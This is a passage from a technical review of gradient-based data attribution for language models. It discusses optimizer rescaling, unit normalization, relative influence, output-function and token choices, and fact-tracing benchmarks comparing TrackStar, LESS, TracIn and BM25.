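AdEMAMix adds a second, slower momentum average to AdamW, but the operator does not include momentum, so both optimizers get the same formula. Sophia divides by $h$, a running estimate of the Hessian's diagonal, without taking a square root. Where the lower limit $\epsilon$ does not apply, a Sophia step weights the gradient by the full inverse of the curvature, as influence functions do. The conflict between one-sided and two-sided division therefore arises only with optimizers that, like Adam, divide by a square root.

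Lion keeps only the sign of each entry, so shared momentum does far more harm than in LESS. With $\beta=0.9$ and a momentum of 1, a candidate's entry would have to fall below −9 to flip the sign. If momentum dominates every entry like this, all candidates yield the same direction and the same score. Fan and colleagues prove, assuming normally distributed gradients, that the variance of the scores is at most $8e^{-\kappa^2/2}$ times the squared length of the validation gradient after scaling by the step size, where $\kappa$ measures how strongly momentum dominates. At $\kappa=5$, the factor $8e^{-\kappa^2/2}$ is about 0.00003.

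They also show that a linear substitute, $\mathrm{sign}(m)\cdot g$ taken entry by entry, spreads the scores as widely as plain gradients do. But the scores can still be wrong, because the substitute flips the sign of the candidate's gradient entries wherever the momentum is negative. A document with exactly the same gradient as the validation data can therefore score lower because of the match.

For each weight matrix, Muon sets all singular values of the momentum matrix $A$ to 1, so it has no divisor for individual parameters and no counterpart to $V$. The operator in the table multiplies the candidate's gradient matrix $G$ from the right. For a gradient that is a sum of outer products $\delta x^\top$, this changes only the inputs $x$, and one can build the operator into the projection matrix, as with Adafactor's column factors.

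Matching the operator to the optimizer did not always help, however. In Fan and colleagues' pretraining runs, AdamW's operator selected better data than Muon's, even when the model was trained with Muon. This suggests that fidelity to the next step is not the only reason to rescale gradients. Rescaling may help for the simpler reason that dividing by a typical size keeps a few large entries from dominating the score.

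## Scaling gradients to unit length

Dividing by $\sqrt V$ evens out the parameters, but some documents still have much longer gradients than others, and a long gradient can produce a large dot product with almost any query. Unit normalization removes this difference by dividing each gradient by its own length. The dot product then becomes the cosine of the angle between the two gradients. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, write both scores as one formula:

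$$\frac{a\cdot b}{\big(\|a\|\,\|b\|\big)^{\rho}},$$

where $\rho=0$ gives the dot product and $\rho=1$ the cosine. Values in between would discount length only partly, but Yu and colleagues use only the two extremes.

### Which side changes the ranking

For a single query at a single checkpoint, dividing by the query gradient's length divides every document's score by the same number, so only dividing by the document gradient's length can reorder the documents. The same holds for text embeddings. *When Does Embedding Magnitude Matter?* (2026) notes that normalizing only the query keeps the document's magnitude in the score.

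The length of the query's gradient matters once a method adds up scores from several checkpoints. Suppose the query's gradient has length 10 at an early checkpoint and length 1 at a late one, and all document gradients have length 1. Document A has cosines of 0.5 and 0.1 with the query at the two checkpoints, and document B has cosines of 0.1 and 0.9. With equal step sizes, the dot products add up to 5.1 for A and 1.9 for B, but the cosines add up to 0.6 for A and 1.0 for B. LESS adds cosines over four checkpoints, each weighted by its learning rate, so a checkpoint gets no extra weight for having large gradients.

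To pool over queries, LESS, the method of Xia and colleagues, averages the raw gradients of a subtask's validation examples and only then scales the average to unit length, so validation examples with longer gradients count for more. LESS then gives each training example its highest score on any subtask, which assumes that cosines for different subtasks are comparable. But in *Improving Influence-based Instruction Tuning Data Selection for Balanced Learning of Diverse Capabilities*, Dai, Zhang and colleagues (2025) computed LESS scores with Llama-3-8B and found that average scores differed widely between benchmarks, and even between questions in the same benchmark. Scaling gradients to unit length does not prevent this, because a query whose gradient points in a direction common in the training data has a high cosine with most training examples. Dai and colleagues therefore standardize the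 scores for each validation example by subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation.

### Two opposite length biases

Chang and colleagues sum the gradients of a document's tokens, while Xia and colleagues average them over the completion, the answer part of a fine-tuning example. This choice reverses the relation between text length and gradient norm. In C4, longer documents tend to have larger gradients, and without unit normalization Chang and colleagues often retrieved long documents unrelated to the query. In the fine-tuning data, gradients get smaller as completions get longer, and selecting by dot product yielded shorter completions than selecting by cosine.

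A simple model that Xia and colleagues sketch in an appendix accounts for both patterns. It treats each token's gradient as a signal $s$ shared by the whole text plus independent noise. Let the signal have length 1 and the noise a total variance of 100 over all parameters, so that the noise in a single token is typically ten times as long as the signal. Averaging $T$ tokens keeps the signal and divides the noise variance by $T$. The expected squared lengths are then

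$$\mathbb E\,\|\text{average}\|^2=1+\frac{100}{T},\qquad \mathbb E\,\|\text{sum}\|^2=T^2+100\,T.$$

With thousands of dimensions the noise is almost perpendicular to the signal, so the cosine between the document's gradient and $s$ is about $1/\sqrt{1+100/T}$.

| | 10 tokens | 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the averaged gradient | 3.3 | 1.05 |
| Length of the summed gradient | 33 | 1,049 |
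| Cosine with the signal | 0.30 | 0.95 |

The sum is $T$ times the average, so both have the same cosine with any query. (This is only approximately true for LESS's update vector $\Gamma$, because a longer gradient also outweighs more of the momentum.)

Xia and colleagues use the model only to explain gradient lengths, but it also shows how completion length affects the ranking. The expected dot product between a query and an averaged gradient is $q\cdot s$, whatever the number of tokens, so short completions do not score higher on average, but their scores vary more. The noise in the averaged gradient has a length of 3.2 for 10 tokens and 0.32 for 1,000 tokens, so the random part of the score is ten times as large for the short completion. When a method keeps only the top few percent of a large pool, many of the irrelevant examples it selects will be short ones whose noise happens to align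 with the query. With summed gradients, the noise has a length of 32 for 10 tokens and 316 for 1,000, so the irrelevant examples selected by chance are long documents.

Cosine reduces this scatter but lowers the scores of short documents more than those of long ones. A document's expected cosine with the query is its signal's cosine with the query, multiplied by 0.30 for a 10-token document or 0.95 for a 1,000-token one. A 1,000-token document whose signal has a cosine of 0.2 with the query would score about 0.19, outranking a 10-token document whose signal has a cosine of 0.5, which would score about 0.15.

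*Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods* (Kim, Jung et al., 2026) corrects for this shrinkage when comparing whole datasets. It treats each example's gradient as a dataset-level signal plus noise. Let $c_A$ be the average cosine between different examples in dataset $A$. Noise then shrinks the average cosine between datasets $A$ and $B$ by a factor of $\sqrt{c_Ac_B}$, and dividing by this factor recovers the cosine between the two signals. Each comparison averages over 64 × 64 pairs of examples, so little noise remains. The correction would help less for a single document, because dividing the 10-token document's score by 0.30 would also magnify its noise, and short documents would again be overrepresented in the top ranks.

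Xia and colleagues doubt the assumption that noise is independent across tokens, because the tokens of a text are related in meaning. A correlation of only 0.01 between the noise in any two tokens raises the length of the averaged gradient of 1,000 tokens from 1.05 to 1.45 and lowers its cosine with the signal from 0.95 to 0.69. The figures for 10 tokens hardly change. Xia and colleagues suggest a model in which each text has a hidden topic that shapes all its tokens, but they do not develop it.

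### When one sentence carries the evidence

The noise model also assumes that every token carries the signal. A long web page may place Carleton College in the United States in one sentence and spend the rest on other subjects. Suppose that a page has $n$ sentences whose gradients are equally long and perpendicular to each other, and that only one of them is relevant to the query. The other sentences don't change the summed dot product, but they divide the averaged one by $n$ and the cosine by $\sqrt n$. The length effect of the cosine then runs the other way:

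| Expected score | Every token relevant, from 10 to 1,000 tokens | One sentence relevant, from 1 to 25 sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Dot product of summed gradients | 100 times higher | unchanged |
| Dot product of averaged gradients | unchanged | 25 times lower |
| Cosine | 3.2 times higher | 5 times lower |

Yu and colleagues provide evidence for the second case. They fine-tuned a four-billion-parameter model on invented facts, so they knew which documents it had learned each fact from. The signal linking each document to a fact was concentrated in a few tokens, and averaging over the whole document obscured it.

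Repetitive pages avoid this dilution because the gradients of their sentences all point in the same direction. For the query "Présent is in the following language:" with the model's wrong answer "English", the third-ranked document in C4 is a page of near-identical notices that an entry is only available in English and other languages. Chang and colleagues suspect that such loosely related statements add up over a passage. Unit normalization does not solve the problem, because a page that repeats one sentence fifty times has the same cosine as the sentence alone, while on a varied page with one directly relevant sentence, the other sentences remove most of the cosine that sentence would have alone.

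After gradients are scaled to unit length, the score depends only on their direction, which may reflect form more than content. Kim and colleagues rewrote questions from five benchmarks in seven answer formats. Different benchmarks in the same format had a corrected cosine near 0.4, while the same benchmark in two different kinds of format had a cosine near zero. They used plain gradients without $\sqrt V$ or $R$, so the result does not apply directly to TrackStar, whose mixed $R$ is meant to suppress shared wording. The result is consistent with the data that LESS selected for MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge. Examples answered with a single letter were 3.7 times as common in that data as in the full pool. Normalization can therefore leave a preference for short completions in place if the target task uses short answers.

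### Relative influence

There is also a theoretical argument for dividing by length. In *RelatIF*, Barshan, Brunet and Dziugaite (2020) observe that influence functions return the same few training examples for many queries. These are mostly outliers and mislabeled examples, which change the whole model and so affect nearly every prediction. Barshan and colleagues instead look for the example that can change the query's loss most without changing the model's losses in general by more than a fixed amount.

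Let $g$ be the gradient of a training document, $q$ the gradient of the query and $F$ the Fisher information matrix. Raising the document's weight in the training loss by $\varepsilon$ changes the parameters by about $-\varepsilon F^{-1}g$ and the query's loss by about $-\varepsilon\,q^\top F^{-1}g$. For any other example with gradient $h$, the loss changes by $-\varepsilon\,h^\top F^{-1}g$. If labels come from the model's own predictions, then $\mathbb E[hh^\top]=F$, and the expected squared change is

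$$\mathbb E\big[(\varepsilon\,h^\top F^{-1}g)^2\big]=\varepsilon^2\,g^\top F^{-1}\,\mathbb E[hh^\top]\,F^{-1}g=\varepsilon^2\,g^\top F^{-1}g.$$

Requiring this to stay below $\delta^2$ limits $|\varepsilon|$ to $\delta/\sqrt{g^\top F^{-1}g}$. The largest possible change in the query's loss is therefore

$$\delta\;\frac{|q^\top F^{-1}g|}{\sqrt{g^\top F^{-1}g}}.$$

Barshan and colleagues call the signed ratio the $\ell$-relative influence. The limit has to apply to squared changes because gains and losses would otherwise cancel. At the optimum the training gradients average to zero, so the average training loss does not change to first order.

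TrackStar replaces $F$ with $R$ and turns the projected gradient $\phi$ into $G=R^{-1/2}\phi$. It then divides $G$ by its length, which is the denominator of relative influence because $\|G\|^2=\phi^\top R^{-1}\phi$. The query's length is constant for each query. If one scales $\phi$ to unit length before applying $R$, the denominator is instead the length of the uncorrected gradient, which does not measure any change in loss.

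The earlier two-parameter example shows the difference. The curvatures are 100 and 1, and the gradients are $(10,1)$ for the query, $(20,0)$ for document A and $(0,5)$ for document B.

| Score | Document A | Document B |
|---|---|---|
| Influence, $q^\top F^{-1}g$ | 2 | 5 |
| Normalized after the correction ($\ell$-relative influence) | 2 / 2 = 1 | 5 / 5 = 1 |
| Normalized before the correction | 2 / 20 = 0.1 | 5 / 5 = 1 |
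| Divided by the length of the parameter change | 2 / 0.2 = 10 | 5 / 5 = 1 |

The last row shows $\theta$-relative influence, a second criterion from Barshan and colleagues that limits how far the parameters move. It ranks documents by the cosine between the query's gradient and the parameter change each document causes. LESS has this form because it compares the query's gradient with the Adam update $\Gamma$. It therefore limits the length of one optimizer step, whereas TrackStar limits the change in losses.

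Chang and colleagues describe their unit normalization as equivalent to $\ell$-relative influence. The equivalence needs a qualification for their mixed matrix, because the derivation requires $R$ to be the average outer product of the gradients of the losses one wants to hold steady. Mixing in $R_{\text{eval}}$ also limits changes in the losses of the other queries. A document that makes "USA" more likely after every prompt about countries then ranks below one that mainly affects the Carleton query. Document length also still affects the scores through $R_{\text{train}}$, which Chang and colleagues build from gradients before scaling them to unit length. In the noise model, a 1,000-token document contributes 1,000 times as much to this matrix as a 10-token one. They report that they needed a larger $\lambda$ for C4 than for single sentences because the longer texts have larger gradients.

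Barshan and colleagues tested the idea on small models. In a logistic regression for handwritten digits, influence functions picked only 2,704 different training images as the most influential for 10,000 test images, while $\ell$-relative influence picked 8,776. The model gave the labels of these images an average probability of 0.168 for influence functions and 0.938 for relative influence, so the second set was far more typical. They then removed the top training image for each of 100 test images and retrained. The test image's loss changed by 0.0106 on average for influence functions and by 0.0086 for relative influence, a difference within the standard errors. The combined change in training losses, however, fell from 0.879 to 0.068, so on this task normalization removed most of the effect on the training set with little loss of effect on the test image.

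The difference is easier to see in a classifier that guesses the language of a surname. For the Russian name "Vasyukov", influence functions returned Russian names that the model had mistaken for Japanese, such as "Tokovoi". The $\theta$-relative version returned similar names, such as "Gasyukov". People who want an explanation will usually prefer the second list, but their preference is weak evidence that those names had more influence on the prediction. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) uses gradient cosine because it did best in an earlier comparison on three minimal tests for similarity-based explanations. Two of these tests check whether the top-ranked example shares the test image's class or subclass, but an example can be strongly influential without sharing either.

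### Effect sizes and groups of documents

A cosine does not estimate how much a document changes the query's loss. Suppose the query's gradient has length 1, and two documents have gradients of length 1 and 10, with cosines of 0.9 and 0.3 respectively. The first document ranks higher by cosine, but a plain gradient step on the second lowers the query's loss more than three times as much, because the dot products are 0.9 and 3.

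Adding the cosines of several documents also does not give a score for the group. Dot products can be added this way, because the dot product of a query's gradient with the sum of two gradients equals the sum of the two dot products. One can therefore total the scores of all pages from a website or all texts by an author. Adding cosines treats every document as if it moved the parameters equally far. In the example, the first document accounts for 75% of the summed cosines but 23% of the summed dot products.

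Storing the length of each document's gradient next to its unit vector would avoid the loss. For C4 this would take about 1.5 GB at four bytes per number, which is negligible next to the size of the index. Users could then rank by cosine and compute totals from dot products. These totals would still be only first-order approximations. Xia and colleagues point out that two copies of an example would count twice, although the second copy probably adds much less than the first.

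Researchers who need effect sizes can also use MAGIC, which backpropagates through the entire training run to estimate how a query's loss would change without a given document. *Small edits, large models* (2026), a study of how Wikipedia advocacy affects language models, uses TrackStar to find documents whose gradients align with a query's, and MAGIC to estimate effect sizes. It applies MAGIC to a single epoch of fine-tuning a one-billion-parameter model on 236 documents, far below pretraining scale.

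### The case for keeping magnitudes

A long gradient can reflect a real effect. If training gives every token equal weight, a 1,000-token document tends to move the parameters further than a 10-token one. If training instead averages the loss within each example, tokens in short completions get more weight, so short examples have larger effects. Xia and colleagues therefore say that the preference for short completions is not a failure of the influence formula. The user may also be looking for outliers. Barshan and colleagues concede that someone checking a dataset for bad examples may want both rankings.

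Normalization can also raise the ranking of documents that have almost no effect on the model. If the model already predicts every token of a document with near certainty, the document's gradient is close to zero, and another training step on it would change the model very little. The cosine between that gradient and the query gradient can still be the highest in the corpus.

A document that had a large effect during training can still have a short gradient at the final checkpoint, because the model may have learned the text early on and now predict it well. Chang and colleagues suggest this saturation as one reason they retrieve fewer entailing documents for facts that occur more than 10,000 times in C4. A method that uses only the last checkpoint therefore has less reason to keep the gradient's magnitude, which is an unreliable measure of the document's effect.

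Chang and colleagues also took one further training step on each retrieved document and measured how much the probability of the answer rose. The rise was larger with normalized gradients, although normalization might have been expected to reduce it because this test does not penalize documents with broad effects. They conclude that normalization removes noise. This agrees with the noise model, in which many of the top documents under a dot product rank highly by chance.

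The test may be less sensitive to gradient length than it seems, though. Chang and colleagues kept their pretraining settings for the extra step, and Adafactor normally limits the size of each update. A single document's gradient can be around 32 times as long as the average over a batch of 1,024, so such a limit would apply to most documents. Those documents would then move the parameters about equally far, which would give a score that ignores gradient length an advantage it might not have in ordinary training.

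## Which tokens and which output function to differentiate

An image classifier makes one prediction per example, with one loss and one probability for the correct answer, but a language model makes a prediction at every token. A web page of 1,000 tokens contains about 1,000 predictions, some nearly certain and others close to guesses. An attribution method has to combine their gradients into a single vector, so it needs a rule for which tokens to include, which function of each prediction to differentiate, and how much weight to give each token.

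### Loss, margin and logit

Let $p$ be the probability the model gives the token that actually occurs, and let $z_y$ be that token's logit. Chang and colleagues compare three output functions $f$: the loss $-\log p$, the margin $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$ (the log-odds used in TRAK), and the logit $z_y$.

Gradient methods assume a linear response to small parameter changes, which is the reason to differentiate something other than the loss. In a logistic regression, the margin $f$ is exactly linear in the parameters, while the loss, $L=\log(1+e^{-f})$, is a curved function of the margin. At $p=0.5$, the loss falls at a rate of 0.5 per unit of margin, so a linear approximation predicts that raising the margin by 2 lowers the loss by 1.0, but the actual drop is 0.57.

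Training, however, moves the parameters along the gradient of the loss. A method that differentiates the margin of a training document therefore has to convert the result back, with the factor

$$Q=\frac{\partial L}{\partial f}=-\frac{e^{-f}}{1+e^{-f}}=-(1-p)=p-1.$$

The loss needs no factor, and the logit gets $p-1$ as well, because that is the derivative of the loss with respect to $z_y$ when the other logits stay fixed. The derivatives with respect to all the logits show how good each conversion is:

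| Output function | Derivative for the token that occurs | Derivative for another token $i$ | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | $p-1$ | $p_i$ | none |
| Margin | $1$ | $-p_i/(1-p)$ | $p-1$ |
| Logit | $1$ | $0$ | $p-1$ |

Suppose the model gives "USA" a probability of 0.6, "Canada" 0.3 and "Mexico" 0.1, and "USA" occurs. The derivatives of the loss with respect to the three logits are −0.4, 0.3 and 0.1. The derivatives of the margin are 1, −0.75 and −0.25, and multiplying them by −0.4 gives the derivatives of the loss. Multiplying the derivatives of the "USA" logit by −0.4 gives −0.4, 0 and 0, which leaves out the competing tokens. With the logit as the output function, a document that raises all three logits equally would seem to help "USA", although no probability changes.

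### One factor for each token

Because $p$ differs from token to token, so does the factor. TRAK instead multiplies a whole example's score by $1-\bar p$, where $\bar p$ is the mean probability over its tokens. (The sign does not matter if one handles queries and documents alike.)

Take a document with two tokens, one that the model predicts with $p=0.99$ and one with $p=0.01$. Apart from its sign, the margin gradient is the loss gradient divided by $1-p$:

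| | $p=0.99$ | $p=0.01$ |
|---|---|---|
| Margin gradient, as a multiple of the loss gradient | 100 | 1.01 |
| After multiplying both by $1-\bar p=0.5$ | 50 | 0.505 |
| After multiplying each by its own $1-p$ | 1 | 1 |

Example-level weighting thus raises the relative weight of the token the model already predicts confidently to about 99 times its value in training. How much this distorts the sum depends on the lengths of the gradients. Yu and colleagues prove that the margin's gradient with respect to the logits has a length between 1 and $\sqrt2$ however confident the model is, while the loss gradient shrinks in proportion to $1-p$. In logit space, the surprising token contributes roughly 100 times as much as the confidently predicted one to the loss gradient, but the two contribute about equally under example-level weighting. In a passage with many predictable tokens and one surprising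 one, the predictable ones then make up most of the vector.

In Chang and colleagues' fact-tracing test on Wikipedia sentences, moving the factor from individual tokens to whole examples cut MRR, the average of one over the rank of the first entailing sentence, from 0.122 to 0.001. The share of queries with an entailing sentence in the top ten fell from 0.194 to 0.001. The example-level factor ranged only from 0.6 to 1.0 across candidate sentences, and they found that it had little effect on any of their scores. The drop must therefore come from the relative weights of tokens within each sentence, which a single factor per sentence cannot correct.

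An example-level factor would be exact if $f$ were the log-odds of the whole text. If the text's probability is $P=\prod_t p_t$, the gradient of $\log\frac{P}{1-P}$ is $\frac{\nabla\log P}{1-P}$, so multiplying by $1-P$ gives $\nabla\log P$, the negative of the loss gradient. The mismatch arises from summing token margins and then correcting the sum as if the text were a single prediction.

With the factor applied per token, Chang and colleagues compared the three output functions in a version of TrackStar that used the second moments, an $R$ from training documents alone and unit normalization:

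| Output function | MRR | Recall@10 | Tail-patch score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | 0.295 | 0.406 | +0.87% |
| Margin | 0.293 | 0.403 | +0.87% |
| Logit | 0.288 | 0.388 | +0.71% |

They conclude that the output function matters little and that the loss does slightly better than the others. The difference between the first two rows is not very informative, because a margin gradient multiplied by $p-1$ at every token is the loss gradient. The gap of 0.002 presumably comes from details of the computation, such as rounding or the stage at which the factor is applied. Only the logit is a real alternative here. Using it reduces retrieval performance slightly, but it lowers the tail-patch score, the rise in the answer's probability after one further training step on a retrieved sentence, by nearly a fifth. The tail-patch score would be expected to suffer because the logit ignores competing tokens,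 and a higher logit raises the answer's probability only if the other logits don't rise with it.

### Which tokens to include

TrackStar leaves the prompt out of the query's loss. If the loss included the prompt, many of the top documents would be those that make the prompt more likely, because a name such as "Carleton" is hard to predict at the start of a text and its loss gradient could easily be longer than that of the completion, "USA".

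The completion does not have to be correct. To trace an error, Chang and colleagues use the model's wrong answer as the target. For the 8B model's story summaries, the target is the entire generated text. Its loss gradient mostly reflects the tokens to which the model assigned the lowest probability.

The same weighting affects short answers. Suppose the tokenizer splits "Addis Ababa" into two tokens and the model gives them probabilities of 0.2 and 0.99. The loss weights their margin gradients by 0.8 and 0.01, so the score mostly reflects why the model named this city. Adding the two margins unweighted would give equal weight to why "Ababa" follows "Addis". For a one-token answer, the weight scales every document's score equally, so the ranking doesn't change.

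Users can also replace the query's loss with another function. *Concept Influence* (2026) defines influence for any differentiable function of the parameters and treats the loss on a test set as one example. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) keeps the language-modeling loss for training sentences but differentiates a separate objective for the model's grammatical preferences. For the Carleton query, one could differentiate $\log p_{\text{USA}}-\log p_{\text{Canada}}$ to ask why the model prefers one country to the other. This equals the difference between the two logits, so adding the same amount to every logit doesn't change it, though it would change a single logit.

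The choice is more constrained for training documents, because the score should predict the effect of training on them. Pretraining computes the loss on every token, so TrackStar includes every token of a document. Instruction tuning usually computes the loss only on the answer, so Xia and colleagues differentiate the loss of the completion. *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods* points out that the gradient of this loss is the update that the example would contribute during instruction tuning.

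If the training run leaves out tokens, the attribution loss should leave them out too. *ssToken* (2025) proposes fine-tuning on selected tokens instead of whole responses, and reports better results than with the full data. If a training example comes from such a run, differentiating its full response would credit the example with updates that never took place.

Yu and colleagues depart from this rule in an experiment on fill-in-the-blank facts. Each training target is an answer between two format markers, and they drop the markers from the loss when computing scores. The markers occur in every target, and the model predicts them almost perfectly. They would have contributed little to the loss gradient anyway, but a margin gradient without a factor would weight them as heavily as the answer.

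### Tokens the model has already learned

The loss gradient shrinks as the model learns a token, so it suits predictions about the next training step but can be badly wrong about where the model learned something.

A token that states a fact might have a probability of 0.01 when the model first trains on the document and 0.99 at the end of training, while a common word in the same document has a probability of 0.9 throughout.

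| Weight on the margin gradient | Fact token | Common word |
|---|---|---|
| Loss, when the model first sees the document | 0.99 | 0.10 |
| Loss, at the final checkpoint | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| Margin without a factor | 1 | 1 |

At the final checkpoint, differentiating the loss reverses the tokens' original order. Differentiating the unweighted margin restores the fact token's gradient but makes the common word's gradient too large, even though the model learned little from that word.

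Yu and colleagues found large gains from the unweighted margin in their benchmark of invented facts. In one task, a new function always returns the same new symbol. A harder version adds one-line distractors that copy the query's wording and end in the right symbol but concern another function. In another task, a rule assigns household objects and other items to one of two queues based on one property. They taught each of 50 facts through up to 50 differently worded documents and measured recall as the share of a fact's $N$ documents that a method ranks in its top $N$.

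| Task and method | Loss, all tokens | Margin, all tokens | Margin, ten highest-scoring tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functions, plain dot product | 0.07 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Functions, TrackStar | 0.14 | 0.91 | 0.96 |
| With distractors, plain dot product | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.99 |
| With distractors, TrackStar | 0.03 | 0.18 | 0.13 |
| Rules, plain dot product | 0.04 | 0.22 | 0.31 |
| Rules, TrackStar | 0.07 | 0.18 | 0.32 |

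All scores average over the included tokens. The output function in the column headings applies to the training documents, while queries always use the margin of their single answer token. This version of TrackStar lacks the division by $\sqrt V$ and the query part of $R$.

Differentiating the margin instead of the loss must improve recall on the first task by shifting weight between tokens of the same document. Restoring the lengths of document gradients does not explain the gain, because cosine similarity ignores length and its recall also rose from 0.08 to 0.99. Yu and colleagues' results on the function task fit this explanation. Among the ten highest-scoring positions in each document, the answer symbol appeared at 0.2 to 1.3 times its normal rate with the loss, depending on the method, and at 5.1 to 11 times with the margin.

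Adding earlier checkpoints did not have the same effect, although it should recover some of the early gradients. TracIn, applied to the loss at eight checkpoints, reached a recall of only 0.21 on the function task. The first of these checkpoints came after an eighth of the training steps, and Yu and colleagues report that the loss fell quickly, so much of the learning may already have happened by then.

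These results seem to contradict the collapse that Chang and colleagues measured, since an example-level factor that hardly varies leaves the unweighted margin almost unchanged. But the models had learned their candidate texts to very different degrees. In the Wikipedia test, $1-\bar p$ was at least 0.6, so the average probability of a sentence's tokens was at most about 0.4. In the distractor task of Yu and colleagues, $1-\bar p$ was below 0.01 for the documents that teach a fact. The loss therefore gave nearly every token in those documents very little weight, whereas in the Wikipedia sentences it still gave informative tokens more weight than predictable ones. The main experiments of Yu and colleagues also used only 50 to 5,000 candidate documents, while the Wikipedia test used 19.6 million sentences. Neither study tested the unweighted margin in full TrackStar on a pretraining corpus,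 so it is unclear whether the gain would carry over.

Example-level weighting was a poor choice in both studies. In the distractor task, $1-\bar p$ is 0.17 to 0.20 for a distractor, roughly 20 to 30 times its value for a document that teaches the fact. Multiplying the margin scores by $1-\bar p$ reduced the recall of every method to 0.02 or less.

Saturation of the query is less serious, because the length of the query's gradient does not affect the ranking at a single checkpoint. Chang and colleagues compared facts that the 8B model predicts correctly with those it gets wrong, always using the true answer as the target. TrackStar's MRR was 0.358 for the first group and 0.379 for the second. The tail-patch scores differed far more (+0.69% and +1.42%), but probabilities that are already high have less room to rise, and the scores also differed for documents found by keyword search, which uses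 no gradients.

### Repeated text

TrackStar returned a page of near-identical notices for "Présent". Every notice contains "English" as a token to predict, so weak matches with a query whose target is "English" add up over the page.

The loss limits this accumulation to some extent, because a language model can copy from earlier text. Suppose it predicts "English" with $p=0.3$ in the first notice and with $p=0.99$ in the next 49. The weights on the margin gradients add up to $0.7+49\times0.01\approx1.2$ with the loss but to 50 with the unweighted margin. The unweighted margin, which works best on memorized facts, could therefore make repetitive web pages a bigger problem. Keeping only the ten highest-scoring tokens would not help much, since all ten could be copies of the target. Yu and colleagues' benchmark uses short texts in varied styles, so their experiments do not test this case.

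### The cost of scoring single tokens

Reweighting tokens adds little computation because it only requires multiplying each token's loss by a fixed number before the usual single backward pass. Selecting tokens by their influence is harder because each token needs a separate score.

Xia and colleagues say that choosing individual tokens to train on might work better than choosing whole sequences, but they call estimating token influences "extremely expensive". It requires the gradient of each token's loss with respect to all the parameters, and a straightforward implementation needs one backward pass per token. LESS therefore scores only whole sequences.

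Yu and colleagues avoid this extra computation by splitting the gradient by token position. A layer's gradient is a sum of outer products $\delta_tx_t^\top$, one for each position, and one backward pass provides all of them. Each term gives its position's share of the document's score. This share is not the influence of that token's own loss, because later predictions also depend on what the layer computes at position $t$, and $\delta_t$ includes their derivatives. Yu and colleagues caution that it is not the effect of deleting the token either, since activations carry information about the preceding text.

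Computing these shares added about 45% to the running time of one influence-function method on 2,500 documents. The job that included TrackStar took about 2.5 times as much compute because it needed a second pass over the corpus. Storing the projected gradient of every position in C4 would increase the index from 87 TB to roughly 38 petabytes, since the corpus averages about 440 tokens per document. Without such an index, every new set of queries requires another pass over the documents.

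Some methods avoid computing separate token gradients by measuring changes in loss directly. To first order, a parameter change $\Delta\theta$ alters a token's log probability by $\Delta\theta\cdot\nabla\log p_t$, so updating the model on the query and running it forward over a document scores every token at once. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) scores each token by the absolute difference in its log-likelihood under two updated models. The absolute value hides whether a token supports or opposes the output, and tokens to which the model already assigns high probability still get small scores because their log-likelihood can hardly change. *Train on Validation (ToV)* (2025) also compares token losses under two models, then aggregates the differences into a score for each example. Because short examples have noisier scores, the method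 bins examples by length and selects equally from each bin.

*Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025) measures the influence of each training token on each query token as the negative covariance of their losses when the parameters vary. A normalized version uses the correlation instead, so that examples with highly variable losses don't dominate. Applied to single tokens, this would also counteract saturation, because to first order the factor $1-p$ scales the covariance and the token's standard deviation equally and cancels.

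A method that scores tokens must also set how many to keep. *T-SHIRT* (2025), a data-selection method that uses no gradients, finds that most response tokens in instruction data depend little on the instruction, and keeps a fixed percentage of tokens across the dataset. Yu and colleagues keep a fixed number per document. Ten worked well for the function tasks, but the rule task needed more. They note that real applications have no known answers to use in choosing this number.

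Token selection can also conflict with unit normalization. In the distractor task, TrackStar with the margin did slightly worse with the ten highest-scoring tokens than with all of them, as the table above shows. Even with only ten tokens, it still divides each token's score by the norm of the whole document's corrected gradient. Yu and colleagues suspect, but did not verify, that this favors the distractors, which have about 12 tokens each, compared with about 240 for the documents that teach a fact.

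## Ablations on 19.6 million Wikipedia sentences

Researchers have tested these corrections most closely on fact tracing, the search for the training examples that taught a model a particular fact. *Towards Tracing Factual Knowledge in Language Models Back to the Training Data* (Akyürek, Bolukbasi and colleagues, 2022) introduced the first quantitative benchmark for the task. Its gradient method already rescaled gradients with the optimizer's second moments and normalized them to unit length, but a simple word-matching formula still did better.

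### The 2022 benchmark

The benchmark takes its facts from T-REx, a collection of Wikipedia abstracts with labels for the facts each sentence states. A fact is a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (Carleton College, country, USA). Akyürek and colleagues made 1.56 million training examples by hiding the subject or object of each labeled fact, then trained a model to fill the gap. The queries are short template sentences about the same facts, also with the subject or object hidden. A training example counts as a true proponent if its sentence states the query's fact.

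The model was mT5-base, a multilingual language model with 580 million parameters. Its pretraining data included Wikipedia, so it could already produce some of the facts. The main test therefore used facts that the model got wrong before fine-tuning on the T-REx examples and right afterwards.

For each query, Akyürek and colleagues scored only the true proponents and 300 distractors, because scoring every example with full gradients would have taken too long and random projection might have made the comparison less clear. A hundred distractors shared the most words with the query, a hundred had the same answer, and a hundred were chosen at random. This task is easier than searching the whole set because it includes every true proponent but leaves out most of the other examples.

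The word-matching formula was BM25, which is standard in search engines. It scores a text by the words it shares with the query, giving rare words more weight and adjusting for text length. It does not use the language model. BM25 reached an MRR of 0.776, while TracIn with both corrections reached 0.486 on the fine-tuned model and 0.624 on the model before fine-tuning. The distractors always included BM25's best matches, so using the full set would not change BM25's score, but it could lower TracIn's and could not raise it.

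BM25 benefits because Wikipedia sentences and template queries use the same names. In a second dataset, Akyürek and colleagues invented entities and gave each one several spellings, such as "entity-4" and "IV-entity". On this dataset, TracIn scored 1.00 and BM25 scored 0.877. Results on later benchmarks also conflict about which of the two retrieves better. Yu and colleagues point out that these benchmarks differ in corpus, queries and task at the same time, so the cause of the conflict is unclear.

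The 2022 paper also includes an early ablation. Each row below shows how one change to the best configuration affects MRR, with the standard deviation over three samples of 200 queries.

| Change | Fine-tuned model | Pretrained model |
|---|---|---|
| No rescaling by Adafactor's second moments | −0.038 ± 0.048 | −0.072 ± 0.023 |
| No unit normalization | −0.034 ± 0.049 | −0.329 ± 0.021 |
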